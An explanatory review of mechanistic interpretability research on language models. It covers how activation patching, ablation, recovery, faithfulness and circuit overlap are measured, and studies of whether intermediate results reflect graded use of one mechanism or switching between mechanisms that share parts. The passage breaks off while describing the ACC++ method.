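# Interpreting partial activation of a model mechanism across varied inputs

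## What it means for a mechanism to be partly active, and how it is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Much of the field studies language models, which are networks that read a text and predict what comes next. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour, writes prompts that elicit it, and searches the network for the parts that produce it. If the search succeeds, the researcher can say which parts make up the mechanism and what they compute together.

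Such an account holds for the prompts behind it. On other prompts the same mechanism often turns out to be only partly active, a phrase that covers four different findings:

- The mechanism accounts for part of the effect. A researcher restores its activity in a disrupted model and gets back, say, half of the lost performance.
- Some of its components reappear. A fresh search on the new prompts returns half of the parts that the first search found.
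- It works on some of the inputs and does nothing on the rest.
- An internal signal that stands for a concept takes a medium value, neither zero nor as high as on the original prompts.

These findings come from different experiments, and a measurement from one can't be converted into a measurement for another. For example, a mechanism could keep all of its components on the new prompts but account for only a tenth of the effect.

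### The parts of a language model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to the vector at every position and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

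A layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives the tokens so far weights that sum to one, then writes a transformed, weighted combination of their vectors into the current position. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Most of this research deals with attention heads and MLP layers.

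OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Since every component writes to the same stream, a component can read the output of any earlier one, and each such connection is an edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in this model. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. The mechanism is the computation those components carry out, which a list of heads alone does not establish.

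Some circuits consist of finer units than heads. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside the model) that researchers take to represent one concept, such as "plural subject". The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

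x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation, each v is a feature's direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Most f values are zero on any given input. A claim that a feature fires at medium strength is a claim about its f value. The error term is not negligible, accounting for between 1 and 15% of the variance in the small model that Marks and colleagues studied.

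### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model performs a small grammatical task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, is named twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named the task and traced how GPT-2 small performs it.

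The model's score is its logit difference, the logit of the right name, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong name, "John". At zero the two names are equally likely, and below zero John is more likely. The average over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

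The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. Induction heads produce the same signal by a detour. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "went", and the induction heads find it there.
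3. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read the signal from the second "John". They pass it to the name-mover heads and so steer these away from both occurrences of "John".
4. The name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the right answer's logit. The last class consists of eight backup name-mover heads, which contribute little in a normal run. Wang and colleagues discovered them when they disabled all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated for the loss.

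This circuit is a dated result, found in 2022 in a 2019 model, and its discoverers knew it was incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09 logits between the two, 87% of the original logit difference. The task is still used as a test case. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, made it one of the four tasks in their benchmark of interpretability methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it in GPT-2 small to study the prompts that the model gets wrong.

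### Patching, ablation and probing

Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run of the model with its value from a run on another prompt. It needs two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a close match on which the behaviour or the answer differs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the experiment as three runs:

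1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of the components of interest.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run, and see how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

Denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the output recovers, the patched activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour in that setting. Noising does the reverse, patching a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary for it.

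Restoring a component and corrupting it can give opposite answers about whether it matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with two toy circuits. In the first, the output needs both A and B. Restoring only A doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. In the second, either A or B is enough, so restoring one brings the behaviour back and corrupting one does no damage. The name movers and their backups resemble the second circuit, so an experimenter who disabled only the name movers would conclude that they hardly matter.

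Denoising patches in a saved activation, and in a late layer that activation already reflects the outputs of earlier components. So even if patching a name mover fully restores the behaviour, the duplicate-token heads may still matter. Full recovery also doesn't show that the name mover is the only route to the answer. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers often present a patch that changes the behaviour as proof that they have found "the" mechanism, although other sets of components might have worked equally well.

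Patching results depend heavily on the corrupted prompt, since a patch can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", so the correct completion becomes "John" and the logit difference changes sign. Hanna and colleagues use a third name instead, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely and brings the logit difference near zero. Both designs are reasonable, but they give the patching scores different zero points.

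Ablation removes information without a matched prompt. The researcher replaces an activation with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input, and looks at what the model can no longer do. Like noising, this tests whether the activation is necessary. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name occurs twice but kept what the sentences had in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The choice of replacement value can change the result.

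Researchers also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is sufficient for that task.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on stored activations to predict some property of the input. It does not change the model. For example, one could collect activations at the second "John" and train a probe to tell whether the first "John" came before or after "Mary". If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, that property is decodable at that position. Determining whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. The probe may also have learned the property by itself, so researchers check for this with control tasks.

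### Recovery, faithfulness and overlap

The result of a denoising patch usually appears as a fraction, the recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same score, normally the logit difference, from one of the three runs. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies the same formula, as a percentage, to a model's stated confidence. The fraction becomes meaningless when the clean and corrupted scores are close, because the denominator approaches zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, returns "invalid" instead of a number in that case.

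Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on logits also roughly add up. Effects on probability do not add up this way, since a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. An effect can therefore be partial when measured in probability but full when measured in logits, or the other way round.

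Faithfulness is the corresponding score for a whole circuit. Marks and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score on the task, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Hanna and colleagues use the model's score on corrupted prompts as the baseline, which comes to the same thing when the ablation uses corrupted activations.

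Other papers use "faithfulness" for different quantities. Wang and colleagues reported the absolute difference between the two scores, which was 0.46 logits for their circuit, where 0 is ideal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) expresses the same result as a ratio, m(C)/m(G), which gives 87%. The formula above would give 94% for the same circuit score if the baseline were −3.56 instead of zero. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) subtracts the relative difference from 1, so a circuit that overshoots the full model by a fifth gets the same 80% as one that falls short by a fifth. Two faithfulness figures are comparable only if they use the same formula and baseline.

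Even with a fixed formula, a higher faithfulness score does not guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited circuits for known mechanisms to make alternatives of the same size, then tested whether circuits that ranked higher on faithfulness also reproduced the model's behaviour better on held-out data. Some alternatives scored higher than the known mechanism but reproduced substantially less of the behaviour.

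When half the components reappear, researchers usually measure this as overlap, or Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges reappear in the other. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap cannot replace a measure of faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Circuits from two search methods both shared many components with a reference circuit, but one method's circuits were more faithful.

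### Four ways to get one half

An invented example shows how little a single intermediate score settles. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, with a logit difference of 4. In the corrupted prompt it is Mary who gives the drink, the right answer becomes "John", and the logit difference (still Mary minus John) is −4. A researcher patches the clean activations of the name-mover heads into the corrupted run, and the score rises to 0:

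recovery = (0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 4/8 = 0.5

A plain ratio of patched to clean score would have given 0/4 = 0 for the same three runs.

Suppose the researcher repeats the experiment on four prompts, each with a clean score of 4 and a corrupted score of −4, and reports the average. Each row of the table gives a recovery of 0.5.

| Situation | Patched scores | What goes on inside the model |
|---|---|---|
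| Half on every prompt | 0, 0, 0, 0 | The name movers run on every prompt, at half the strength they had on the prompts where the researcher first found them. |
| All or nothing | 4, 4, −4, −4 | The name movers do the whole job on two prompts. On the other two they do nothing, and other components supply the answer. |
| Two mechanisms | 0, 0, 0, 0 | On each prompt the name movers supply half of the effect and a separate computation supplies the other half. |
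| A second pathway | 0, 0, 0, 0 | A single mechanism is fully at work, but its signal reaches the output by two routes. The patch restores one, and the other still carries the corrupted signal. |

The scores for single prompts immediately identify the all-or-nothing case, but they can't distinguish the remaining three, which all produce the same row of zeros. If effects on the logit difference add up, name movers running at half strength account for four of the eight logits between the corrupted and the clean score, so something else must account for the other four. "Half on every prompt" therefore describes only how strongly one mechanism runs, and the remainder may well come from a second mechanism.

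A patch can also reach 0.5 without restoring the mechanism at all, if it damages the model so that it no longer favours either name. This too brings the logit difference from −4 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise looking at the two logits separately, because a patch that restores the mechanism should raise the logit for "Mary", whereas damage may only lower the one for "John".

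Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on two signals, the name that occurs twice and the position of its first occurrence. They wrote prompts that altered one or both signals, and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into ordinary runs. With the position intact and the name randomized, the logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 2.45. With the position inverted and the name intact it fell to −0.99, and with both inverted to −3.16. Across all the results, the logit difference is roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as 1 when intact, 0 when random and −1 when inverted. The average error is 7% of the baseline. The intermediate value of 2.45 thus came from losing one of the two signals the heads carry. On its own, it would have looked just like a mechanism running at about two-thirds of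 its strength, and ruling that out required prompts that altered the signals separately.

An intermediate result has four possible explanations. The first is graded use, in which one mechanism handles all the inputs and contributes more on some than on others. The second is switching, in which the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs, and the intermediate score is an average across them. These mechanisms may share some components. The third is mixing, in which several mechanisms each supply part of the output on the same input. The fourth is a measurement artifact, in which the mechanism may be fully active or absent, and the score is intermediate because of how the rest of the network responds to the intervention, or because of the researcher's choice of prompts, replacement values and formula.

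## The view that one mechanism is used to different degrees

Two kinds of experiment support the view that a model uses one mechanism to different degrees. In some, circuits that looked different performed the same function, and in others, strengthening a weak component corrected the model's answers.

### One circuit for names and colours

An early criticism of circuit research was that each circuit explained only one task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this by comparing indirect object identification with the coloured-objects task, which looks nothing like it. Its prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The researchers used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the second task.

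GPT-2 Medium uses largely the same heads for both tasks, each of which requires copying one item from a short list. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The two circuits differ in the step between detection and copying. For names, S-inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while for colours, a few "content gatherer" heads direct them to the right colour by passing on which object the question is about. The most important 2% of heads for each task make up a combined set of 32, of which 25 (78%) belong to both circuits. The other seven are three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which matter only for names, and three content gatherers, which matter only for colours.

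The S-inhibition heads are still active on the colour task, but they attend to right and wrong colours alike, which makes their signal useless. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is idle. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the S-inhibition heads gave 81.5% accuracy, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%. As expected from the names circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

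The jump in accuracy shows that the connection from S-inhibition heads to mover heads still functions on a prompt about colours, and that it was contributing little because its input was poor. It doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could have identified the wrong colours on its own, because the experimenters supplied that information to the heads.

Overlap is not always this high. GPT-2 Medium's circuit for completing a year so that a war ends after it began has 18 components, of which only four also belong to the colour circuit and three to the names circuit. Even the overlap between names and colours shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the heads that GPT-2 XL uses for names did the same job on the colour prompts, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover, though they no longer ranked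 among the most important. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from this line of work that reuse can occur, but that one should assume neither reuse nor its failure in a new setting.

### Different circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined how far a circuit can change when the task stays the same, varying only how common the words in the prompt were. In GPT-2 XL, the set of important heads changed, but their functions largely stayed the same. This result counts against treating half the components as half the mechanism.

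Each prompt is a meaningless string of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, or from a control pool that mirrors the word frequencies in the training text. The words are lowercase, and their lengths match across the bands. The five models are from the Pythia family, whose training text is public, and have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All but the smallest answer correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band.

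Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It goes through the model's edges, replaces the signal on each with its value from a corrupted prompt, and discards the edge if the output hardly changes. They ran the search on three fresh sets of prompts for each of the five models in each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seem specialized when compared by their edges. Two circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in all five models. Circuits for rare words are also larger in the four bigger models. In Pythia-1.4B, only 15.4% of the edges found in at least one circuit appear in all five conditions.

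If these differences reflected separate mechanisms, the edges specific to one band should improve accuracy mainly on that band. The test starts with the strict core, which is the set of edges common to all five conditions. It then adds the edges labelled as specific to one band and measures the gain in accuracy on each band.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
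|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The added edges help the other bands 81 to 97% as much as their own, while adding the same number of random edges gains at most 0.03. Oddly, in every model the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, which suggests that the test added all of a circuit's remaining edges and not just those unique to one band. The conclusion holds either way, because the edges a rare-word circuit has beyond the core help common words nearly as much.

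The strict core alone keeps 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. The strict core also contains most of the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying.

Repeating the search within a single band produced nearly as much variation as changing the band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches on the same kind of prompt, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used to find the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several routes can carry the same signal, the algorithm must keep one and drop the rest, and a slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

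They also swapped internal states between bands by inserting the residual stream from the last position of one prompt into a prompt from another band, then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. But the swaps worked best late in the network, for example at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the vector may already contain the finished answer. The result therefore shows that the bands store answers in the same format, but it is weaker evidence about how the model arrives at them.

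A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 accuracy points remains on the own band and is statistically significant in all five models. It disappears when the ablation uses zeros instead of corrupted activations, which Bayat Makou and colleagues take as a sign that the ablation method caused it. However, zero ablation reduces the three largest models' accuracy to nearly zero, leaving little room for any advantage to show.

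A second task gave similar results. In six-token prompts, the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Across three length-matched bands, the added edges helped other bands 94 to 99% as much as their own, and the looser core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant own-band advantage, of 0.019 points. Circuits for rare words were not larger in this task, so that pattern is probably specific to the copying task. This replication did not include the swaps of internal states.

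The study can't rule out small or fine-grained specialization. Depending on the model, an own-band advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study also treated each edge as a single unit across all token positions and did not examine features inside components. The tests would therefore miss two bands using one edge at different positions, or one head for different features. Larger differences should have been detected, since the same procedure found separate mechanisms in small models trained to have them.

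### Keeping an edge or keeping a component

Researchers disagree over how much of a circuit is active partly because they run the circuit alone in different ways. Suppose a circuit includes one edge from an attention head to a later MLP layer, and the head also feeds 40 other components. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edge carries the clean signal, and the other 40 carry a corrupted one. In source-level evaluation, the head counts as part of the circuit, so all 41 edges carry the clean signal, including those excluded during the circuit search.

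Most circuit studies evaluate at the source level. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core's accuracy is about 97% at the source level but 12% at the edge level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap is smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points. The same set of edges could therefore look like a barely active mechanism or an almost complete one, depending on the evaluation level. The 78% overlap between names and colours is also a count of heads, so it doesn't show which connections the two tasks share.

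### Evidence that strength itself varies

The copying experiments show that one mechanism can underlie dissimilar circuits, but graded use also requires the mechanism to run more strongly on some inputs than on others. The most direct evidence for this comes from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines why a model can solve a task under one wording and fail it under another, using 17 simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or a word's antonym. Its main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

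One study looked for attention heads whose output, translated into vocabulary words, describes the task. For example, on a prompt about the capital of Japan, one head's output corresponds to "cities". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt explained the task in words or only gave examples. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt had the same effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the strength of their activation rose with accuracy.

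Yang and colleagues then intervened on prompts that the model got wrong. They replaced the heads' outputs with a scaled-up average from successful prompts. This corrected some of the failures, and the later heads that retrieve the answer promoted that answer more strongly. Unlike in the colours experiment, the inserted signal represented the task, not the right or wrong options, so the model still had to find the answer. However, the share of performance that the heads account for ranges from 10% to 90% across tasks, and some failures involve a competing task that the prompt also suggests.

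Arithmetic is a broader but less direct test. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words. For each model, they identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for sums in digits, then measured how much those units contributed to each sum in words.

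The more the units contributed, the more likely the model was to be right, and this relation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English. When the units contributed little, accuracy was close to zero. Models sometimes failed even when the contribution was large, so another step must sometimes fail. The overlap between the digit circuit and the English circuit was only 0.145, which on its own would suggest that the models hardly reuse the circuit. De Varda and colleagues do not claim that the shared units perform the same computation in both formats.

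Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, claim that three Llama models use one mechanism to different degrees when solving arithmetic problems written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They took the activations of neurons shared by all three formats from a run in which the model succeeded, and inserted them into a run in which it failed on the same numbers in another format. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the inserted activations come from the last token and the later layers, where a probe can already decode the answer. They may therefore have already contained the answer, in which case the result is little evidence of whether the shared neurons could have computed it in the failed run.

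### Reuse at the level of features

In larger models, shared components are easy to find but hard to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components common to the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer but different features within it. An attention head can also change its role, and *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. The head may respond to different facts, or its output may affect later components differently. The case for reuse is therefore stronger if the same features recur across tasks.

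*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports such cases. The researchers used attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features were active on a single prompt and how strongly each one affected the next. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for all three languages contained many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, along with features specific to the language of the answer.

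A less expected example involves addition. When the model added 36 and 59, one active feature represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in text with no written sum, such as a reference list where the model had to predict the publication year of a journal volume. The year follows from the volume number and the date of the journal's founding, so the model had to add to predict it. A researcher who had seen this feature only in written sums could easily have mistaken its activity in a reference list for noise.

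### What graded use predicts

Suppose the name movers are the only mechanism at work, and on a new set of prompts they run at half strength. On the original prompts the clean and corrupted logit differences were 4 and −4. On the new ones they should be about 2 and −2, because a weaker mechanism makes the model less sure of its answer. Patching in the clean activations then raises the score from −2 to 2. That is half the original effect in logits, but the recovery is complete:

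recovery = (2 − (−2)) / (2 − (−2)) = 1

Graded use alone therefore predicts a smaller logit effect and a less confident model, but a recovery close to 1 rather than 0.5.

This view also predicts that the mechanism's strength and the model's performance rise and fall together across prompts, as they did for the task-describing heads. Amplifying the mechanism where it is weak should improve the answer, and weakening it where it is strong should make the answer worse. If the model still fails when the mechanism is running at its usual strength, weak activation did not cause the failure.

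## The view that different inputs use different mechanisms with shared parts

A mechanism can also look partially active because the model uses a different mechanism for some inputs and the two share components. The usual circuit search can't detect this because it always returns one circuit, however mixed the prompts are. It estimates how much the output depends on each edge for every prompt, averages these attribution scores over all the prompts, and keeps the highest-ranking edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what this circuit contains when the prompts need different mechanisms.

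### One circuit from two tasks

They began by deliberately mixing unrelated tasks. One pair was addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one circuit from each of three prompt sets, which contained 600 addition prompts, 600 binding prompts, and 300 of each. Every circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges. They measured faithfulness with the formula of Marks and colleagues, so a negative score means the circuit does worse than the model with every component corrupted.

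| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the binding circuit are almost useless for each other's task, which suggests that the model uses separate mechanisms. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit dedicated to that task, so a researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that a single mechanism handles both.

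The edges show that the search had combined two circuits. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for binding, and 2% in neither. Someone who found the mixed circuit first and then repeated the search on addition alone would see only 43% of its edges reappear. That would look like a partly active mechanism, but the composition of the first dataset explains it completely.

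The same figures show that separate mechanisms can share many parts. All three circuits are the same size, so the addition and binding circuits must share at least 28% of their edges, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 5%.

The mixture can be uneven. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences of names scores −0.47 on indirect object identification. When sentences from that task make up 30% of the search data, the resulting circuit reaches 88% of the dedicated circuit's score on them, and at 40% it matches that score.

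These results come from EAP-IG, a search method that uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge. In all ten combinations of model and task pair, the evenly mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. A much slower method that ablates every edge gave the same pattern on the one pair it was practical for Rai and colleagues to test. A cruder gradient method reproduced the pattern in seven of nine pairs. One exception was addition with binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding. A search on mixed prompts can therefore also miss one of the mechanisms almost entirely.

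### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Researchers are unlikely to mix addition and entity-binding prompts by accident, so the more practical question is whether prompts for the same task can need different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven for indirect object identification, 17 for entity binding, five for addition and three for sequence completion. Some variants changed the complexity, for example from two names to three. Others changed the syntax, such as the order of the names or which box the question was about. Still others changed the domain, for example by replacing real names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

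They then paired variants that differed in only one respect and tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts. This gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each model tested only on the tasks it could do.

A borrowed circuit will rarely score exactly as high as the variant's own, so the researchers set a noise floor to identify differences small enough to be chance. They drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and noted the difference. They did this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if the borrowed circuit scores below the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' floors. The floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056.

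| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In sequence completion, every pair transferred both ways. That task is the closest to the copying task on which Bayat Makou and colleagues found a single mechanism.

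The noise floor accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from repeating the search. Where the floor is very low, even a trivial difference counts as a failure. For example, two of the five addition pairs count as one-way, although no addition circuit falls more than about 0.03 short on another variant.

The best evidence for switching within a task comes from the seven pairs of prompt variants in which neither variant's circuit works on the other's prompts. Three of these pairs compare real names with "Person X", one in each of the three models. A fourth, in Llama, compares prompts with three names to prompts with two names and a filler sentence. The models answer at least 98.8% of the prompts in these four pairs correctly, so the failures can't be due to one variant being too hard. The other three pairs compare questions about the last of eight boxes with questions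 about an earlier box.

Even in these pairs, though, a circuit borrowed from one variant keeps much of its performance on the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for real names scores 0.56 on the "Person X" prompts, where the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.83. The "Person X" circuit scores 0.60 on the real-name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the real-name circuit. No borrowed circuit in the seven pairs scores below 0.39, and in each pair, the borrowed circuit that comes closer to the original falls short by between 0.06 and 0.18. By contrast, circuits borrowed between addition and binding score near zero. If these variants do use separate mechanisms, the parts they share must account for much of the circuits' performance.

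Entity binding in Qwen shows how this can depend on the input. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differ only in which box the question is about. On questions about the eighth box, that variant's own circuit scores 0.93, and the circuit for the first box scores 0.27. (The main text of the paper presents this as a fall from 0.93 on the first circuit's own prompts, but the detailed results give 0.80 there.)

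The overlap between these circuits declines steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and the eighth. The first-box circuit, however, still scores 0.68 on the seventh box before dropping to 0.27 on the eighth. We would expect a steady decline in overlap if the mechanism changed gradually with position. The sudden drop in score looks more like a switch between mechanisms, and it suggests that Qwen handles the last item in a list differently from the others.

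Overlap is a poor guide to transfer. Its median is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. If the circuits are of equal size, they share about 70%, 71% and 62% of their edges, respectively. Two searches on separate halves of the same variant overlap by 0.58, or about 73% of their edges. An overlap of 0.5 on new prompts is therefore close to the most that this search method returns when nothing has changed.

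### Why a circuit might transfer in only one direction

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the 86 one-way pairs. One mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

In Llama, the results for sentences with two and three names are consistent with the three-name mechanism containing the two-name one. The three-name circuit scores 0.98 on two-name sentences, higher than the two-name circuit's own 0.90. The two-name circuit scores only 0.57 on three-name sentences, compared with 0.98 for the three-name circuit. Tracking three people plausibly requires everything that tracking two does, plus something extra. If so, a two-name sentence activates only part of the larger mechanism, but that part runs at full strength and is sufficient for the sentence.

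With partial overlap, each mechanism has parts of its own, and the shared parts happen to be enough for one variant but not the other. The lists of edges can't show which explanation is right. Every circuit must contain exactly 5% of the edges, so a small mechanism is padded with unimportant edges and never appears as a neat subset of a larger one.

Some one-way results probably occur because the search did badly on one of the variants. Qwen's circuit for lists of three boxes scores only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for other list lengths score between 0.82 and 1.55 on those same prompts. Every other circuit therefore passes the test on three-box lists, and the three-box circuit fails everywhere else. All six of these pairs count as one-way, but they show only that the three-box circuit is poor. The 86 pairs are weak evidence for switching unless we know that both circuits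 in a pair explain their own prompts well.

### Tracing a circuit for a single prompt

Identifying a separate circuit for each prompt prevents averaging across prompts from merging two mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++, which needs one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompt. Its results therefore don't depend on how a researcher chose to corrupt the input.

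ACC++ explains why an attention head attends from one position to another. The head computes a score for each pair of positions:

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d is the residual stream at the position the head writes to, x_s is the residual stream at a position it reads from, and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, u and v, each with a strength σ:

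score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Each term works like a channel. It raises the score when one position contains uₖ and the other contains vₖ. The method then takes four steps:

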